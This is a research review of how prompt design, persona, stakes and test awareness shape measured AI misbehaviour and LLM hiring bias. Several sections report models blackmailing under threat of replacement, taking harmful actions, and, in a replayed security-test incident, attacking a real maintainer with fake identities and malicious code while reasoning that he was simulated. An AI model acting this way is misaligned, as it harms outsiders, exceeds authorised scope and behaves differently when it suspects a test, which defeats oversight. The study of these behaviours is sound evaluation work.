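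In one workplace, asking before sending a message that could harm the company may have been good judgement. In another, many models approved a deployment without reading all the evidence, which looks more like carelessness than scheming. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the four workplaces where the behaviour was most open to a benign interpretation. In the more capable half of the models, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller, though they were still nearly always in the expected direction, and the strategic share of the explanation fell. The apparent trend towards greater sensitivity depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour.

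### Values and relationships written into the prompt

Other experiments have varied features closer to a persona. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in dilemmas in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and coding, where they could use three acceptable tools and three harmful ones. With no ethical outlook in the prompt, 70.3% of runs ended in a harmful action. A utilitarian outlook raised this to 98.7% and a virtue-based outlook to 92.9%, while a rule-following outlook lowered it to 65.6%.

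The figure for virtue is misleading because the prompt defined virtue as loyalty, reliability and obedience to whoever the agent served. This definition largely determines the agent's choice when that party's interests conflict with everyone else's. The agent also took far fewer harmful actions when it had to infer its goal from its situation than when the goal was explicit (44.2% against 70.3%), but the explicit version told the agent to bypass constraints when necessary.

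Hryszko instead varied the agent's relationship with its colleagues. In the blackmail scenario, one version of the prompt described the agent as a trusted member of the team for the past 18 months, another said that colleagues doubted its reliability, and a control version gave neutral facts about the company. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted coercively in 41.5% of runs with the neutral prompt, 19.0% with the trusting prompt and 37.5% with the distrustful prompt. The other three models, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Grok-4, acted coercively too rarely for the experiment to detect an effect.

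Hryszko attributes the fall to trust, but the text expressing trust also included a statement that the model was not being tested. The neutral text had no such statement, so either the trust or the statement could have caused the fall. Separating their effects would require two more conditions, one with only the trust and one with only the statement.

A job description can matter even more. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested how GPT-4o mini decided whether to follow the links in emails. The model let through under 1% of fraudulent emails when the prompt made it a security-focused assistant, and 97% when the prompt emphasised efficiency. These rates don't show how well it distinguished fraudulent emails from real ones, because an assistant that blocked every email would also let no fraud through.

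Litvak also tested two Gemini models in a two-by-two experiment that varied the system prompt and the wording of each request. The system prompt had a much larger effect than the wording. In the wider study, an instruction's effect also depended on the model. With the same instruction, the share of genuine emails blocked rose 2.6 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

### Do the effects simply add up?

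The logistic model in *Propensity Inference* has no terms for interactions between factors. Järviniemi and colleagues briefly checked whether efficacy mattered more when the agent had a goal, when nobody was watching, or under particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and harder to estimate.

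The blackmail scenario contains both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested these separately and together in smaller models, with 100 runs per condition:

| Scenario includes | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 28% | 18% | 3% |

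The study concludes that a model needs both pressures. Gemma's interaction is 28 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 27 percentage points. But the same table could arise if the two effects add in log odds. If Gemma's true rates were 0.01% with neither pressure, 0.4% with the conflict and 1% with the threat, the conflict would multiply the odds by about 40 and the threat by about 100. Together they would multiply the odds by about 4,000, raising the rate to about 29%. A hundred runs can't distinguish 0.01% from 0.4%, so the experiment would need thousands of runs in the low-rate conditions to show whether the effects add in log odds.

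The same study added a short permissive instruction, which told the model that it could use any strategy and any information to reach its goal:

| Model | Usual prompt | With permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

For anyone choosing a model to deploy, this interaction between model and instruction is very large. The instruction would seem harmless in a test of Phi-4 alone but not in a test of Ministral. The odds rose about tenfold in Ministral and fourfold in Gemma. Phi-4's result is also compatible with a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, so its sensitivity in log odds is unknown. The instruction did affect Phi-4's reasoning, since the share of its replies that mentioned using the affair as leverage rose from 23% to 56%. Llama 3 8B became incoherent with the longer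 prompt, so its rate of zero is weak evidence of restraint.

Adding a threat doesn't always make such a difference. In SchemeArena, pressure such as a warning that the agent would lose its contract raised scheming by 2 to 8 points when the agent had no stated goal, but only slightly when it had one. Unlike in the blackmail scenario, the goal had a large effect even without pressure.

The available tools could also interact. In a hypothetical example, removing one tool cuts a behaviour from 60% to 10%, but removing all the tools leaves it at 60%. An additive model could fit these rates only if the other tools strongly suppressed the behaviour. Removing them but keeping the first tool would then raise the rate from 60% to about 95%. A much lower rate would mean that the effect of removing the first tool depends on which others are available.

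Wang and colleagues varied both the stakes and the simulated system's response to harmful actions. Lowering the stakes from possible deaths or catastrophic losses to minor fines raised the rate of harmful actions from 70.3% to 88.2%. The rate was 64.1% when the system refused to carry out such actions and 98.7% when it gave only mild warnings. These figures describe each change separately, so they don't show whether the stakes matter as much when the system blocks harmful actions. The study used only 16 scenarios. It changed the stakes by changing the instructions to the scenario generator, so other details of the stories may also have changed.

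A p-value reported alongside an interaction can also come from a comparison that doesn't test the interaction. Hryszko reports that the trusting text reduced coercion by 22 points when Gemini could reason in a private scratchpad, but by 7.4 points when it could not. The quoted p-value of 0.018 is for the difference between the two coercion rates under the trusting text, 20% and 35%. The interaction is the difference between the two reductions, 14.6 points. With 100 runs per condition, its standard error is about 9.4 points, so chance could plausibly explain it.

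If the factors in *Propensity Inference* interact, its estimates depend on the mix of prompts, as an AMCE does. Suppose that a goal conflict triples the odds of unsanctioned behaviour when the prompt states a goal and has no effect otherwise. An additive model would yield a multiplier of roughly 2.7 if 89% of prompts stated a goal, and about 1.2 if 20% did. Others can use the published transcripts to check for interactions between the largest factors without running the models again.

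### When the model suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently because it realises that the workplace is artificial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could measure only stated awareness, and only in models whose reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to look for any suspicion that these models expressed without prompting.

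Recent Claude models had the highest rates of expressed suspicion that the scenario was a test. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed suspicion in 30% of the runs checked and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 46%. In one email workplace scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 expressed suspicion in 96% of runs and took the unsanctioned action in 89%, so it must have done both in most runs. Suspecting a test did not stop it from misbehaving, and it may have been playing along with what it took to be fiction.

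The researchers then used the same logistic model to estimate how the 12 factors affected suspicion in the three Claude 4.5 models. As expected, goal conflicts and threats raised suspicion, but they at most doubled its odds. Oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size, although they had barely influenced unsanctioned behaviour. Irrelevant material had a modest effect in two models. The researchers found these results harder to explain than those for behaviour.

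A goal conflict can therefore affect behaviour in two ways, by giving the model a reason to disobey and by making the situation look like a test, and the estimated effect of the conflict includes both. Comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not would not reliably separate the two, because suspicion was not randomly assigned and the runs may differ in other ways. The researchers considered estimating the effect of suspicion on behaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence either way. An experimenter can instead vary the cues that suggest a test, as in the replay of a real incident described two sections below.

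Another problem is that a model may have read about a published scenario during training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a related one about corporate espionage. The models clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or reached the length limit while explaining why they would not do it. These refusals might reflect better values, training against this scenario, or recognition of a well-known test. The study concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

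## Hiring decisions by employers and by language models

An experiment with invented scenarios can predict real behaviour only if its subjects respond to a scenario much as they would to a real situation. Hiring is a good place to check this because researchers can send fictitious applications to real employers and count the interview invitations.

### The same employers, tested twice

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, did this in Germany and then surveyed the same employers. They sent out 3,002 applications for apprenticeships, one per company, and recorded which ones led to an interview or assessment test. Eight weeks later, they asked each company to judge eight similar applicants online. They told respondents that these applicants were invented, but not that the company had already received a fake application. Of these employers,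 480 (16%) completed the survey, giving 3,840 judgements.

Both experiments varied whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name. They also varied education: some applicants had only the Abitur, the school certificate that qualifies Germans for university, while others had also started college and dropped out. The effects on the chance of an invitation were:

| | Real applications | Survey |
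|---|---|---|
| Turkish rather than German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Some college rather than the Abitur alone | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |

The survey came close to the overall invitation rate but got both effects wrong, whereas the best survey format in the Swiss referendum study did the reverse. Forster and Neugebauer had expected the survey to get the effect of names wrong, since few employers will admit to ethnic discrimination, but not the effect of education, which employers can openly take into account. Respondents who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers came no closer to the real decisions, and neither did those who spent more time on the survey.

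The researchers also checked whether the survey and field results differed because employers who answer surveys discriminate less than those who don't. They repeated the field analysis with only the companies that had completed the survey, and the results didn't get closer together. This is weak evidence, because with 480 applications the standard error of the name effect is about 4.6 points, too large to reliably tell an effect of −7 points from no effect.

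### Were the experiments comparable?

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the two designs were too different to compare. Every applicant in the field experiment had average grades and a middling social background. The survey added better and worse grades, higher and lower backgrounds, and a lower school certificate. Only 310 of its 3,840 profiles matched the field experiment on all three, and employers saw most of those after seeing profiles that did not match. The names and photographs also differed, and the survey respondents knew researchers were watching them.

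The mix of applicants alone could change the average effect. If a Turkish name put applicants with average grades at a 10-point disadvantage but made no difference to others, the average effect would be −10 in the field experiment, where all applicants had average grades. It would be −3.3 in a survey with equal numbers of applicants at each of three grade levels, even if employers behaved identically in both.

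Forster and Neugebauer had checked for this by analysing only the survey profiles with average grades and backgrounds, and the match was no better. But that left about a ninth of the profiles, so the standard error was again around 5 points. Pickett adds that employers still judged these profiles alongside stronger and weaker ones. A wide range of grades can draw attention from names to grades.

Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that no survey can copy a field experiment exactly. In a field experiment, a fictitious applicant competes with real ones whom the researchers never see, so identical profiles would not make the competition identical. They add that reusing the same names and photographs would have made employers suspicious. Controlling for the first name or photograph in the survey also did not change the effects of ethnicity and education.

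Pickett is right that the two experiments measured different averages, but he does not show that this produced the gap. If, as his reply implies, a survey predicts behaviour only when its applicants match the real competition, researchers who can't observe that competition can't know which survey to run. *Too Soon to Dismiss?*, a reanalysis by Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth, found that the original results did not hold up in every robustness check. It concludes that differences between occupational fields explain the data better than a general failure of surveys does.

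### Norms and costs

Möller and Petzold's 2026 review, *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, compared 16 validation studies on subjects including hiring, deviant behaviour and digital privacy. Vignettes often identified the right causes when social norms were weak or the stakes were low, although they overstated how often people would act. They tended to get both the causes and the frequency wrong when norms were strong and the stakes were high, as in hiring discrimination.

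The education result suggests that norms are not the whole explanation. Employers have no reason to hide a preference about education, yet the survey failed to reproduce the real effect. Interviews also take up staff time, which may matter even when the norm does not. Möller and Petzold drew their pattern from the same 16 studies that it explains, so it still has to be tested on new studies.

The problem is different for a language model that screens applications. The model faces no consequences for its answer in a test or in use, and a "yes" is the same kind of output in both settings, but the prompt can differ.

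### Identical applications, different names

In *correspondence experiments* like the one in Germany, researchers send out applications that are alike except for a detail, usually a name, that signals the applicant's group. In a well-known American experiment from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

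Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. A difference between groups in the actual applicants' scores would not have shown bias, because one group might have been better qualified. The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. They also asked the models to identify the applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

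Most of the eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated women and members of minorities moderately higher. In GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

### When an instruction stops being enough

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a case where context mattered greatly. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight Gemma and Mistral models. Names signalled whether an applicant was Black or White and male or female. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

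With short prompts, interview rates for Black and White applicants were almost equal. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. For the three commercial models, the results depended on the combination of features:

| Prompt, with an instruction against bias | Racial gap in the commercial models |
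|---|---|
| Short, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| Meta details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returned |

The racial gaps always favoured Black applicants. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. The comparison with the last row is imperfect because the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under the selective rule, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

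Karvonen and Marks conclude that instructions against bias work in simple prompts but fail in realistic ones. This is a claim about an interaction between instruction and realism, and it also requires results without the instruction. An invented example with two possible outcomes shows why:

| Prompt | Gap without instruction | Gap with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 points | 0 points |
| Realistic, if the instruction fails | 10 points | 10 points |
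| Realistic, if it works as before | 14 points | 10 points |

In the second row, the instruction no longer has any effect in the realistic prompt. In the third, it removes 4 points, as it does in the short prompt, but realism adds 10 points that the instruction doesn't remove. The study's main results fill only the right-hand column, so they show that the instruction is not enough in realistic prompts but don't show whether it has lost its effect.

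*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on full Japanese résumés, with and without an instruction to ignore gender. Without the instruction, the models rated women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The instruction barely reduced this difference, and in Llama 3.3 70B the estimated preference for women was larger with it. Removing the name from the résumés eliminated nearly all of the difference. These results support the view that instructions have little effect when the materials are detailed, but the study had no short prompts for comparison.

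Because these gaps are measured in percentage points, a prompt change that makes a model more selective can also reveal a bias that was already present. A name that multiplies the odds of an interview by 1.5 adds only 0.7 points if the model would otherwise interview 98% of applicants, but 10 points if it would interview 50%.

To see whether the models' own representation of race or gender was responsible, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the open-weight models. They used a separate set of synthetic prompts to find the direction u along which activations for the two groups differed, and the midpoint b between the groups. They then replaced every activation v with

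v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. The edit gives every applicant the same neutral position and leaves the rest of the activation alone. It reduced all the gaps to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the résumé contained no name but mentioned a historically Black college, which suggests that the college and the names act partly through the same representation. That representation could include other things the names suggest, such as social class.

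Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but race and gender never appeared as factors in its reasoning, so reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

### Newer models

The largest of these comparisons covers fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of them 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name, and a larger set for gender. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Some of the results were:

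| Model | Callback rate, race test | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (2026) | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the thirteen models released since 2024 significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after a correction for multiple tests. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models.

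The only older model in that comparison is GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues tested it on teaching applications. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they also used different tasks. One used a short profile and a yes-or-no answer, while the other used a full application and a rating from 1 to 5. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task as well as on the model's age.

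The choice of scale matters here too. Llama's gap is larger in percentage points, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which called back nearly everyone, has the larger gap in odds. A White name raised an applicant's odds of a callback from GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30%, while a Black name raised the odds of a callback from Llama by only 13%.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any measured demographic difference.

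One of their checks at first seemed to show that rewording the prompt lowered the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White ones. But the Black and White names were on different applications, and those with Black names happened to be weaker. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Even a well-planned factorial experiment can lose its balance when researchers analyse or rerun only part of it.

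*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias from names in four models, using 210 résumés and six answer formats. In paired comparisons, however, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one the model chose.

With short, standard prompts, name effects in current models are mostly small, and some models show none. These results don't settle whether the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found have disappeared, because Gao and colleagues named the company but didn't describe its culture, and Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately kept their prompts minimal.

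### What changed in training

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models towards favouring Black applicants and later towards neutrality. They can't test this with their data, because they compared finished models from different companies. They also gave every model the role of a hiring manager, so they can't separate the role's effect from the model's default behaviour.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran the same hiring experiment on the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one. The researchers varied the race, gender and apparent age of one applicant, kept the other the same, and put each applicant first in half of the trials.

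The post-trained models were about 1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than the base models to choose Black applicants and women. Most of the racial shift came from two models, in which post-training mostly removed a penalty against Black applicants. In Gemma 3, the penalty fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and in Granite 4, a penalty of 6.5 points became an advantage of 1.0. The average racial shift across the other eight models was close to zero, which gives little support to the idea that post-training generally creates a preference for Black applicants.

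The effect on age was more consistent. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points on average, and lowered them in eight of the ten models. Intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 pointed to supervised fine-tuning as the source. Post-trained models also gave more weight to qualifications, so some of the age penalty could be an existing preference that training amplified along with the models' other preferences. Amplification can't explain the result for Granite 4, which had no age penalty before post-training and a 10-point penalty afterward.

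Graduation dates signalled age, but they may also have affected what else the models inferred about the applicants. If two applicants have the same job history but one graduated twenty years earlier, the older one may seem to have progressed slowly or left something out. Part of the penalty could be a response to that impression rather than to age.

### Believable details and new reasons

The graduation date illustrates a general difficulty with adding realistic detail. Some details, such as an applicant's telephone number, only make a scenario more believable. Others, such as a rule to interview only the top 10%, give the subject a new reason to choose one option. A detail is of the second kind if it would give a careful recruiter who already believed the application was real a reason to change her decision.

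A detail that makes an application credible can also change how employers judge the applicant. In the German field experiment, all the applicants had an address in the town of Siegen so that the researchers could collect replies by post. To explain why they were applying elsewhere, each cover letter said that the applicant wanted to return to their home town, where the job was. This made the application more credible, but it may also have suggested that the applicant would stay. The survey left this explanation out. Forster and Neugebauer showed that the distance from Siegen did not affect invitations, but they could not measure the effect of the explanation because every real application included it.

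Company descriptions are similarly ambiguous. Meta's careers page includes language about diversity, which could lead a model to favour some applicants. Karvonen and Marks removed that language and the gaps stayed about the same size, so it was not necessary to produce them. A model may still associate Meta's name with particular hiring policies, although descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

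The added detail in *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) changes the question. Its hiring prompts set the same kind of choice in, for example, a San Francisco start-up in 1985 or 2024, and the model must pick the candidate most hiring managers there would prefer. A model that gives different answers for the two years may only be describing a change in hiring practices.

Adding a new reason changes what the experiment measures, because it changes the mix of cases being averaged. Suppose a model has no gap in ordinary hiring and a 10-point gap under a top-10% rule, and a fifth of hiring decisions follow such a rule. The average gap in use is then 2 points. An experiment without the rule would measure a gap of 0, and one that added the rule to every prompt for realism would measure a gap of 10 points.

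More believable prompts are still useful because models easily recognize an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time and, when asked an open-ended question, identified the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The researchers then disguised the test by using four applications of different quality. Each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so no group was linked to better or worse applications. With this disguise, only 2% of the open-ended answers called the request a test.

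A similar approach could separate the two kinds of realism in company descriptions. One version of the prompt would use the real description, and another would describe an invented company in neutral terms at the same length. Each would appear with and without the top-10% rule, and with and without the instruction against bias. If the neutral description produced the same gap as Meta's, the cause would be the extra text or the more realistic setting, not anything the model knows about Meta.

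## A real incident in a security test, replayed under changed conditions

Researchers had invented every person in the workplace scenarios, so an agent that suspected it was being tested was right. In July 2026, however, agents in a security test acted against real people. Researchers later replayed the most serious case with some details changed, to find out what would have stopped the model.

### Ten runs out of 122

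The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. To measure their full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

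Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives Mythos 5's share as nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this on its own. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used messages and accounts that one agent had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

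### Editing the model's notes

A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary from which the model continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, produced such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They edited the summary and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet.

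The original summary called the real people "personas", and the researchers changed this and similar wording in every condition. They then prepared 16 further edits. Some stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, or that real people would suffer the consequences. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. The number of these edits ranged from zero to 16 in steps of two, and each model completed 25 runs at each level, or 225 in total.

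The researchers drew the edits for each run at random from the compatible combinations, rather than making one edit at a time or testing every combination, which would have taken up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 versions of the summary. This design is good for measuring the effect of the amount of evidence. It could also give a rough average effect for each edit, but only in a model whose behaviour varied.

Mythos 5's rate of continuing the attack did not change as the edits accumulated. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. As with the near-zero rates in the blackmail scenario, the odds could change greatly at a rate this close to 100% with little visible change in the rate, though such a change would hardly matter to the maintainer.

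The researchers had more success when they added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. With this section and all 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. One of the edits already excluded the maintainer from the authorised targets, so the section added little new information. The instruction seems to have mattered more than the facts. But the researchers never tested the section without the other edits, so we don't know how well it would work alone.

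The summary also still listed further steps in the attack. To a model reading it, the summary would have looked like its own notes, with both a statement that the target was a real outsider and a plan to continue. The model might have treated the plan as a decision that already took the target's status into account.

### What the models said when asked

In separate calls, Järviniemi and colleagues gave the models the same summaries and asked about the attack directly. With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would cause such harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question, and was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8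 and Opus 5 when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

As with the personality questionnaires, a model's answer in one call poorly predicted its behaviour in another. A direct question also makes the model consider harm, which it may not do while working. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

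In the runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model also replied more often that this person was simulated. New evidence does not explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and found that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

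The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, such as treating instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them most. Because 14 of the 15 had appeared in Mythos 5's own answers, the list may suit that model better than the others. That mismatch would affect the ranking of the models more than the direction of the errors.

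### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and they recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
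|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring because it mostly held back when it expected the attack to fail.

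The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share s of runs and never attacks in those, and that it attacks at rate a in the rest. The measured rate is then

(1 − s) · a

For Mythos 5, with s = 0.02 and a measured rate of 60%, a is about 61%. A newer model with a measured rate of 1% could have the same a if it recognised the test in 98% of runs, or an a of 2% if it recognised the test in half of them. In the first case it would be as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to spot a test, and in the second it would be far safer, but the measured rate is the same in both. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

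Thinking that the outside world is fake could instead raise a model's attack rate, because the model would expect nobody to be hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues leave open whether training or awareness explains the newer Claude models' lower rates, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about it. Some evidence for training comes from a September 2026 account of other incidents, in which Anthropic describes adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning and finding less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. But that experiment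 measured reasoning rather than attacks, and both explanations could be partly right. Keeping the model fixed and varying the signs that it is being tested would separate them better than comparing models.

The size of the improvement also depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated replication of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This improvement is much smaller than the one in AISI's 100 challenges.

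### How much the model's belief mattered

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Deceiving a character in an exercise would be less serious, so the judgement depends partly on whether the model thought the maintainer was a real person.

The September account covers four incidents in which the prompt told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic first concluded that they attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that claim and tested the belief by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models.

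In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside computers installed. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. If the stated belief had been driving the action, a change this large should have made the model go ahead less often. Only a line explicitly stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

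Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Part of that gap could arise because Anthropic asked the copies a question that the original model had not faced. But when Anthropic asked the model a similar question at different points in the transcript, the rate at which it acknowledged real-world effects fell from a peak of 88%, soon after it chose the plan, to almost zero. This change must have come from the context, because the question stayed the same.

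The other incidents show that belief can play a different role in different models:

- An internal research model had stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. Inserting a statement that the environment was real into its reasoning made it stop in every replay, while a statement that the environment was simulated made it continue in every replay.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.

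Timing also mattered when Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This may help explain why a blunt statement worked in Anthropic's replays while similar statements failed in AISI's, where they were part of a long summary. The two studies also differed in the incident and the wording, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that crosses the message's content (a fact or an instruction) with its position.

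Summarising the record could affect the results. In Anthropic's transcript, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects jumped from near zero to about 40% after one of the automatic summaries. Every AISI replay began with a summary, so the results may not apply to a model that still has the full record.

### Starting from something that happened

A replay avoids the circular analysis that can arise when researchers tune a scenario until a model misbehaves. Nobody adjusted AISI's security test to produce this attack, and at least one model had acted this way when the consequences were real. The researchers could also check the model's claims about the maintainer against the facts, which they could not do with a fictional maintainer.

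Selection still takes place, but after the runs are finished. AISI chose the most alarming of 122 runs, and chance may have played a large part in it. The internal research model's transcript was instead misleadingly reassuring. It seemed to show the model stopping when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so anyone who had read only the original transcript would have mistaken a rare outcome for the model's usual behaviour.

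Replays can correct that kind of error, but only from the starting point onwards. The chance of an attack is

P(attack) = P(reaching the starting point) · P(continuing from there)

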